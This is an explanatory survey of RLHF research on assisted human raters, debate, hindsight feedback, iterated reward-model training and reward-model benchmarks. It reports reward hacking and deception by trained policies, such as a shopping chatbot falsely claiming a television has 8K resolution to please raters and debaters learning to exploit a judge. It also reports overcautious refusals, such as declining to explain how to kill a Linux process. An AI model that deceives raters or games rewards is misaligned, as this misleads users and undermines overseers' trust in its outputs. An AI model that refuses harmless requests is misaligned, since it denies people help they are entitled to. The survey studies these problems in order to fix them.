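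Bugs that a critic invents can cancel the gain from the real ones it helps raters find. Suppose 30 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and an unassisted rater catches 10 of them and raises no false alarms, leaving 20 wrong labels. With a critic, the rater catches 20 but also accepts invented bugs in 10 of the 70 sound programs, so there are still 20 wrong labels. The labels made with the critic may be worse for training if it keeps flagging the same harmless habit, since the reward model would then learn to penalise that habit. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce consistent new biases, and that they don't know which balance of real and invented bugs is best for RLHF.

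In a test closer to the labels that RLHF uses, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave substantially lower ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures are not directly comparable because the critic selected the answers in the first group. Some contractors may also have believed the critique without checking it.

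OpenAI trained the critic with RLHF but did not retrain a code-writing policy on the labels raters produced with its help. McAleese and colleagues considered such retraining the ideal test but found it too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Google DeepMind, looked at what an assistant should show raters. Raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On its own, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual rater.

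Even when an assistant is better than a rater overall, people may still judge some sentences more accurately. Jain and colleagues ranked the sentences by the assistant's confidence, which they measured by running it 50 times and counting how often the valid runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore gave the uncertain sentences to people and had the assistant label the rest.

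Ten groups then rated the uncertain sentences, and nine of the groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows three of the groups. The 45% figure follows from the other numbers in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy (%) | When the assistant was right (%) | When the assistant was wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
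| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

Only search results with quotations improved accuracy significantly. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped raters most when the assistant was right, but raters followed it so often when it was wrong that most of the benefit disappeared. Warnings that the output might be misleading did not prevent this, and neither did a bonus for accuracy in a follow-up experiment.

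Accuracy over the full set reached 91.3% with quotations for the raters and majority votes on the uncertain sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Practice may explain part of the difference, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the raters had improved so much that the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Jain and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the labels and did not retrain a policy on them.

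One of the ten groups saw a debate in which two outputs from the assistant argued for opposite verdicts. These raters did no better than those without help, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read as any other group and the assistant had not been trained to argue both sides.

Debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over unfamiliar claims about science and technology, with three turns of at most 100 words each. The share of people who picked the true claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one claim, which was true in some sessions and false in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false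 belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for correction. Even after debate, accuracy was not far above guessing. The researchers did not train a policy either.

### Judging after the consequences

All of these methods help a rater assess an answer before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the judgement in *RLHS*. They argue that a rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences this prediction. A policy can then earn reward by making the rater too optimistic.

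Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot can see the specifications, but the customer can't:

| Option | Price | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback wrongly claimed that television B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A rater who gave feedback at that point would be pleased, because they seemed to have found the right television for $1,010. With hindsight feedback, the rater learns whether the purchase meets the requirement before giving a rating. A chatbot trained this way recommended television C.

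Liang and colleagues score the outcome as −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Here C scores 1, A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77, and B scores −1 if it lacks 8K.

The method simulates purchases because waiting for real ones would be slow and, for riskier advice, could harm people. A language model plays the customer, talks to two chatbots and decides what to buy from each. A simulator then shows the customer the outcome of each purchase, and the customer chooses the better service only after seeing both. The simulator does not take the chatbots' claims as input, so a false claim can't improve the reported outcome.

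There is also a mathematical argument for waiting longer. If each step after the conversation counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward per step varies by at most R, then a rater who sees N steps misjudges the difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 for a rater who sees no later steps, about 1.1 for one who sees 20 and 0.05 for one who sees 50. The result assumes the rater sees what really happens, which a simulation can only approximate.

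Unlike the assistance studies, this one retrained policies on the improved labels, but the labels came from Llama 3.1 70B simulating a customer. With immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.71 for outcome. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the outcome to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained 8-billion-parameter chatbots with 200 people, who each completed one shopping scenario. Participants chose a product and rated the service. They then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to keep the product.

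| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase (%) | 64 | 23 |

The first row matters most for collecting feedback. People who rated the service before the outcome gave both chatbots nearly the same score, although one left its users much worse off. More ratings of this kind would not have revealed the difference. Short-term feedback from users of a real product has the same weakness.

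The participants did not spend their own money, and the requirement was a single feature that a product either had or lacked. The consequences of career advice or a medical recommendation are much harder to simulate. Even in the shop, raters who learned only about the purchased product could miss what the chatbot had left out. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a suitable model for $950 and omitted another suitable one for $770. The customer bought the $950 model and, seeing only that it had the right racks, had no reason to complain. Showing the rater every option after the purchase would expose the omission, but this requires a simulator with information about every option.

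### Trust in the assistant

Assistance may not solve the problem, because a rater who can't check an answer may also be unable to check a critique of it, and will then pass on the assistant's opinion as a human label. Raters differ in how readily they defer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes people correcting data that an AI system had filled in. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, because they left fewer of its errors in place. Whether the first suggestions were accurate made no difference to how people treated later ones.

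The objection is strongest when the model assisting the rater makes the same mistakes as the policy. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as the versions of ChatGPT in the study, and reward models in an ensemble can make many of the same mistakes when they share pretraining. A critic that shares a blind spot with the policy will leave the rater more confident in a wrong answer.

A similar objection applies to hindsight feedback, since the rater has to trust the simulator. Liang and colleagues reply that the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors. This removes the chatbot's incentive to lie about a product, but it could still learn to recommend products whose outcomes the simulator consistently overrates.

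A partial solution is to report raters' accuracy separately for cases where the assistant is right and where it is wrong, as Jain and colleagues did. In their experiment, showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, this help would raise overall accuracy only while the assistant was right about more than 53% of the answers. It was right about 60.5%, which leaves little margin, and a policy trained on the resulting labels would tend to move towards answers that the assistant gets wrong. Showing only quotations did not lower accuracy in either case, so it carries less of this risk.

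A developer can also check whether raters verify what the assistant tells them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this with language models as judges of code and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and human raters may behave differently, but both conditions are easy to test before collecting labels.

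Such tests should use errors that remain after training, because planted ones can be easier to find. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF policy.

The most direct test would be to train two policies that differ only in whether their raters had assistance, then compare them on tasks whose answers a program or unhurried experts can check. None of these studies did this with human raters. The closest results come from two 2026 experiments with AI judges, cited by Carro and colleagues. In one, training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, it improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

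## Collecting new feedback as the model changes

Even accurate labels describe only the answers that raters saw. Training changes the policy, and its new answers can differ so much from the labelled ones that the reward model scores them inaccurately. Developers can ask raters to compare the new answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Researchers call this loop iterated RLHF.

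### How a reward model goes stale

Suppose raters prefer longer answers up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the starting policy writes answers of 40 to 80 words, raters pick the longer ones and the reward model learns to reward length. More comparisons of such answers would not change this. The policy then learns to write 160 words, and its score keeps rising although each word past 100 makes the answer worse.

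*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the general case. If a reward model can't represent the true preference exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's answers generally won't best fit the current policy's. Ordinary RLHF may therefore fail to find the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. With limited data, estimation error can also make a reward model less accurate as the policy changes.

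*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to check for this problem without collecting new feedback. Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. Errors that both reward models share would not show up in this test.

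A reward does not always go stale as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. But this was a short run with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, on questions with answer keys.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic was an early user of this feedback loop. Its raters chatted mostly with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two replies at each turn. They first made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with a model that had not yet had RLHF. In another 52,000, they compared replies that a reward model had picked, usually from 16 candidates. The last 22,000 used replies from RLHF policies that Anthropic updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

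In each round, Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy. Anthropic expected the reward model to be least reliable on high-scoring answers, since its training data had few of them, and the latest policy was the best source of more. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, Anthropic showed raters answers from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and stages of training.

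To check whether the benefit came only from having more data, Anthropic trained one policy using 44,000 first-stage comparisons and another using about 15,000 from each of the three stages. All other settings were the same, and raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Better labels may explain part of this result, since Anthropic suspects the quality of its raters improved during the project.

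The final reward model still predicted a much larger improvement than raters reported. A significant part of this gap arose because raters' conversations with the policy differed from the prompts used in training. New feedback therefore has to reflect what users currently ask as well as how the policy currently answers.

Fresh comparisons also need to include good answers. Earlier in the project, policies had learned to give exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the data. Anthropic had asked raters to pick the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations moved towards harm and rarely showed a thoughtful response to a harmful request. More comparisons of the same kind might not have helped. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness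 prompts in training.

Meta ran a larger version of the loop for its Llama 2 chat models, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches (*Llama 2*, 2023). Before each new round of training, it gathered comparisons of the latest models' answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. Each batch included answers from both the new model and the previous one, so Meta could also use the labels to check whether the new model was better.

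Meta trained five successive versions of its model, the first four by fine-tuning on answers chosen by best-of-n. It trained the third version only on answers sampled from the second, and the third got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. Keeping old comparisons for the reward model would not have been enough, because the policy itself was trained on these answers.

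Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons. It saw no divergence between these scores and those from its own reward models, and suggests that the repeated updates may have prevented it. This is weak evidence, because Meta's own reward models were trained on some of the same public data, and Meta did not report a run without the updates.

### Four rounds against a gold reward

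Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the parts of the loop separately. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, a gold reward model with 7 billion, and proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. Each experiment had four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
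2. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on the comparisons.
3. They trained a policy for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty.

They varied three choices and ran nearly every combination they tested with eight random seeds.

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all comparisons | All comparisons worked best |
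| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model; mean or lowest score across rounds; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
| Policy at the start of the round | Original starting policy; previous round's policy; a blend of earlier weights | Original starting policy was most reliable |

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward at large distances, even when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 comparisons. The first-round reward model had just as many, so the improvement came from newer answers rather than more data.

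Pooling all the comparisons raised gold reward further, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Much of this extra gain probably came from having more data, since a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. By the fourth round, the pool held 4,000 comparisons. The first round was also easy to improve on if these reward models behaved like those of Gao and colleagues, which were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With pooling, the compute needed to train the reward model grows every round.

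The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four, whichever options Wolf and colleagues tried. Average scores understate the remaining overoptimisation. When they put proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared the full distributions, the two moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

Policies that had already overoptimised were hard to recover. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When the policy was restarted each round, with comparisons sampled the same way, gold reward improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy's answers becoming less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces, so a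 better reward model is of little use once the policy has stopped producing good answers.

Restarting throws away the policy's progress, so the researchers also tried a compromise:

new starting weights = (1 − η) × previous starting weights + η × previous final weights

With η at 0 the policy restarts, and with η at 1 it continues from where it stopped. Intermediate values led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. These values worked better with the 160-million-parameter reward model. Using the mean or lowest score of the reward models from all rounds also worked better with that model, and came close to the results of pooling the data.

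The loop is not guaranteed to settle. In the earlier example, suppose the reward model learns only from the latest answers. Once the policy writes 160 words, raters prefer shorter answers and the reward model learns to penalise length. The policy then writes 20 words, raters prefer longer answers, and the cycle starts again. Research on predictions that affect their own outcomes has proved that such loops converge under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition, since a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

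### Updating the reward model without new labels

To avoid collecting new comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's answers. The weight of a comparison between answers A and B is

(current probability of A / starting probability of A) × (current probability of B / starting probability of B)

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. The researchers retrain the reward model with these weights, then continue training the policy and measure the KL penalty from its current version.

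With a 1-billion-parameter policy on Reddit summaries, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. The weights may have contributed little, because large weights make training unstable and the researchers therefore raised them to the power 0.001, which turns even a weight of e^100 into about 1.1. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the reference for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on retraining the reward model.

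Reweighting also can't add information about answers missing from the data. If every labelled answer has 40 to 80 words, no set of weights will show that raters dislike 160-word answers.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that trains the reward model on the policy's new answers without asking anyone to label them. The method uses the reward model's own scores to sort the answers into good and bad, leaves out ambiguous cases, and trains the reward model on the contrast. If the reward model confidently overrates an answer, that answer would count as good, and the update would strengthen the error.

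### A policy that shapes its own reward model

Human labels do not fully remove this danger, according to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). The policy produces the answers that the next reward model learns from, but ordinary training ignores this influence and treats the reward model as fixed.

Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and J the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty. Because retraining makes φ depend on θ, a change in the policy affects J in two ways:

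dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the effect of answering differently while the reward model stays the same, and it is all that PPO follows. The product is the extra term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering. Its factor dφ/dθ describes how the policy's answers change the retrained reward model, and ∂J/∂φ describes how changes in the reward model affect the policy's average reward. If L is the reward model's training loss,

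dφ/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

Training without the extra term can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. New labels may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. The reward model can also create new errors as it corrects the latest ones, if it is too simple to fit all the answers or no longer trains on older answers.

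Training a policy to maximise the reward it will get after the reward model is retrained can help, as a simple case shows. Suppose raters give scores, and the reward model is fitted by least squares and can raise or lower all its predictions by the same amount. After retraining, its average prediction for the policy's answers equals their average true score. Maximising the reward after retraining therefore maximises the true score, whereas ordinary training maximises a reward that is about to change. The argument does not hold for comparisons, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A policy trained on the later reward might then gain by producing answers whose labels inflate the scores of its other answers.

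The exact term requires inverting a huge matrix, so the proposed correction uses an approximation. When the labels are scores, it adds the following to an answer's reward:

−γ × (r − u) × s

Here r is the proxy reward, u is the true score, γ sets the strength of the correction, and s measures how strongly a training step on an answer would change that answer's score. Suppose γ is 0.2 and s is 2. An answer with a proxy reward of 5 and a true score of 3 gets a corrected reward of 4.2. An answer with a proxy reward of 4.5 and a true score of 5 gets 4.7, so the better answer now has the higher reward. For comparisons, the correction replaces r − u with the difference between the predicted and true probability that the answer beats a reference answer.

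A developer does not know the true preference, so Gauthier and colleagues offer a second version that estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update made an answer look worse relative to the reference, the reward model had probably been overrating it. In their main experiment, this estimate had the correct sign about 93% of the time.

That experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy on 500 prompts, one per round. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens, and training reinforced the one with the highest corrected reward. Another language model then compared how the trained policies answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

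| Correction, compared with the standard loop | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, excluding ties (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With access to the true preference | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| With the estimated error | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |

Only the version with the estimated error would be available in practice. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 52.5%, compared with 61.3% for the other version.

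The "true preference" was also far from a human one. It came from the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigned to each answer, which is not the same as truthfulness. The researchers did one training run per method and trained only the reward model's final layer. They compared trained policies only with each other, so the results can't show whether the standard loop made the policy worse than it was at the start.

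### Data retention, restarts and reward model capacity

Wolf and colleagues found that the loop reduced overoptimisation, while Gauthier and colleagues warn that it can reinforce errors. The difference probably comes from how they ran it. The clearest collapse occurred in a simulation that represented each answer as a point in a ten-dimensional space, with the highest true value at one point.

| | Wolf and colleagues, best version | Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | Gauthier and colleagues, language model |
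| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| New labels per round | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Labels used for retraining | All | Latest 50 | Latest only |
| Policy in each round | Restarted | Continued | Continued |
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters | Two layers of 32 units | Only the final layer trained |

In the simulation, the policy trained with the standard loop first approached the best point and then drifted away. Gauthier and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. When the small reward model trained on every label collected so far, the standard loop came close to the best point. Keeping the latest 500 labels instead of one did not reliably help. When the reward model had 256 units per layer and trained on only the latest 50 labels, the collapse largely disappeared. In this setting, the collapse occurred when the reward model was too small and also lost most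 of its old data.

In the answer-length example, a reward model can learn that 100 words is best only if it has comparisons of short and long answers and can represent a preference that rises and then falls. A model that can only change the reward by a fixed amount per word would at best learn to ignore length.

Gauthier and colleagues did not test restarts, but the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest that restarts matter separately from how comparisons are sampled. With the same sampling method, restarted policies improved while continued ones got stuck. A restart stops the policy from carrying its exploits into the next round, even if the reward model has not yet learned to penalise them.

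For now, the evidence favours keeping all comparisons, restarting the policy and using a capable reward model, much as Anthropic did in 2022. The correction may still help where storing or retraining on old data is impractical, but nobody has shown that it helps a language model trained with those simpler measures. Four rounds are also too few to rule out a slower collapse, although the language model experiment with 500 rounds used only 500 comparisons in total, half as many as Wolf and colleagues collected in a single round.

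Both experiments assume the new labels are right. If a policy has learned to sound convincing, human raters will mislabel its newest answers too, and pooling will carry those labels into every later round. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking answers that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. Those answers are good candidates for relabelling, preferably by raters with more time or expertise than the ones who approved them.

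## Testing reward models on benchmarks

Each round of feedback produces a new reward model, and the developer has to decide whether to train a policy against it. Training a policy just to test the reward model is slow and expensive. A benchmark is a quicker test that uses fixed prompts with answers of known quality. The reward model should give the best answer to each prompt the highest score. RewardBench 2, a benchmark from 2025, takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters.

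### The items in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. New prompts matter because a reward model and a policy can both do well on familiar ones, which would make the benchmark look more predictive than it is.

| Domain | Prompts | What a good answer does | How the team checked it |
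| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then a person |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote of sampled answers, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | A language model with a rubric, then a person |
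| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Bad answers respond to an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several right answers | Written and checked by hand |

In *RewardBench 2*, each prompt outside the Ties domain has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the good one highest. Guessing therefore gives 25% accuracy, compared with 50% in the first version, Ai2's *RewardBench*, which measured ranking accuracy on pairs of answers.

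The stricter format also lowers the scores of good reward models. Suppose a reward model ranks the good answer above each of three bad ones 90% of the time. If its mistakes all fall on the same prompts, it gets 90% of the sets right. If no prompt has more than one mistake, it gets only 70% right, because each bad answer causes a mistake on a different 10% of the prompts.

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. One prompt is to name a color of the rainbow. If "red" scores 3, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1, the gap between right and wrong answers (1.5) is larger than the gap between the right ones (0.5). If "green" scored 1.2, the order would still be correct, but training would push the policy to output "red" every time. The Ties score depends on both the order and the gaps.

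### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues reported, in percent:

| Reward model or judge | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
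| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Later scores are higher. *Skill-RM* (2026) describes a judge based on Qwen3.5-27B that scored 85.0%. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects results, listed 86.5% for a Skywork version trained on more comparisons and 92.1% for an unnamed model.

These numbers may not be comparable, because researchers run the benchmark in different ways. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties and sets aside 500 of the other prompts to develop its method. Just leaving out Ties would widen Skywork's lead over LMUnit in the table from 2.0 points to 4.2. Small gaps also mean little because some domains have few prompts. For a reward model near the top of the table, the average has a standard error of about 1 point.

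Older benchmarks leave less room to measure improvement. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the Skywork version trained on more data scores 96.0% on RM-Bench. Models that led the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Scores on the two RewardBench versions also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those that Malik and colleagues trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

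A high average doesn't guarantee good performance in every use either. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that leads the table scored only 67% to 72% on Ma and colleagues' test of personal preferences, where guessing gives 50%.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question in seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. All the answers came from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

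They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table, "matched" reward models started from the policy's own model family and learned from comparisons that covered the prompts used in PPO. The others started from a different model family or learned from different prompts.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
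| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine matched | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matched, weak | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five mismatched | 65.6 to 72.9 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but among the nine stronger matched reward models, a 19-point gap in score made almost no difference to the policy. The reward model with the highest score of all, 72.9, was also the best at picking answers, but PPO against it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

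The experiment doesn't explain why the mismatch does so much damage. It also doesn't show how quickly each policy overoptimised, because Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from each set of runs. Policies trained with two reward models that have the same result in the table could perform very differently after that checkpoint.

### Objective mismatch

Benchmark scores are only weakly related to the quality of the trained policies. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this kind of problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward, and judge the result with other tests or with users. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The two judges with nearly equal accuracy are an extreme case, since one of them led to a policy that collapsed.

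Lambert and Calandra give the example of a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. If neither the training comparisons nor the held-out ones include this harmless use of the word, a reward model can learn that refusing requests about killing is good and still predict the held-out comparisons well.

They also point out that reward models typically agree with only 60% to 75% of held-out human choices, and that nobody knows how much of the shortfall comes from the reward model. If raters contradict each other on a quarter of the comparisons, no reward model can do much better than 75%. DPO doesn't fully remove the mismatch, because the comparisons it trains on can still differ from what users want. The paper is a position paper and has no experiments of its own.

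### Accurate scores that are too close together

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. In a simple policy with one adjustable number (a logit) per answer, a training step changes each answer's logit by

step size × probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the true order of four answers is A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The policy gives A half the time and B half the time, and almost never gives C or D. Two reward models both use the range from −1 to 1:

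| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model 1 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.9 | −1 | 6 of 6 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 of 6 |

Reward model 2 gets half the pairs wrong but improves this policy far faster than reward model 1. With reward model 1, the policy's average score is 0.99. At a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and B's falls by the same amount, so A's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%. With reward model 2, the average score is 0, so A's logit rises by 0.5, B's falls by the same amount, and A's probability rises from 50% to 73%.

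The difference is in the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy actually gives. It is 0.0001 for reward model 1 and 1 for reward model 2. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time 10 times longer. Larger steps could compensate in the example, but a developer normally uses one step size for all prompts, including those where the scores are far apart. GRPO, another common algorithm, divides the scores by their spread within each group of answers, which would remove the difference in this example. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that the implications of their theory hold with GRPO.

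The best reward model also depends on the policy. If the policy in the example mostly gave C and D, reward model 2 would push it towards D, the worst answer. With best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters, so small distances between them are not a problem and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, with the multi-objective model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They varied how many of the reward models' training comparisons used the policy's own answers instead of answers from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the gold reward's scores together without changing their order.

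| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For roughly the first two passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models even worked better than the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, since one of the six reward models compared was built to be accurate and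 slow.

Accuracy still matters, particularly in longer training. With the learned reward models, gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies. The least accurate had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in gold reward. In the main experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

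The row for the dataset's answers may worry developers most. Of the three learned reward models, that one had the highest accuracy on answers from other sources, which is what a benchmark measures, but the lowest on the policy's own answers. Reward models like it raised gold reward poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

### Errors that do no harm

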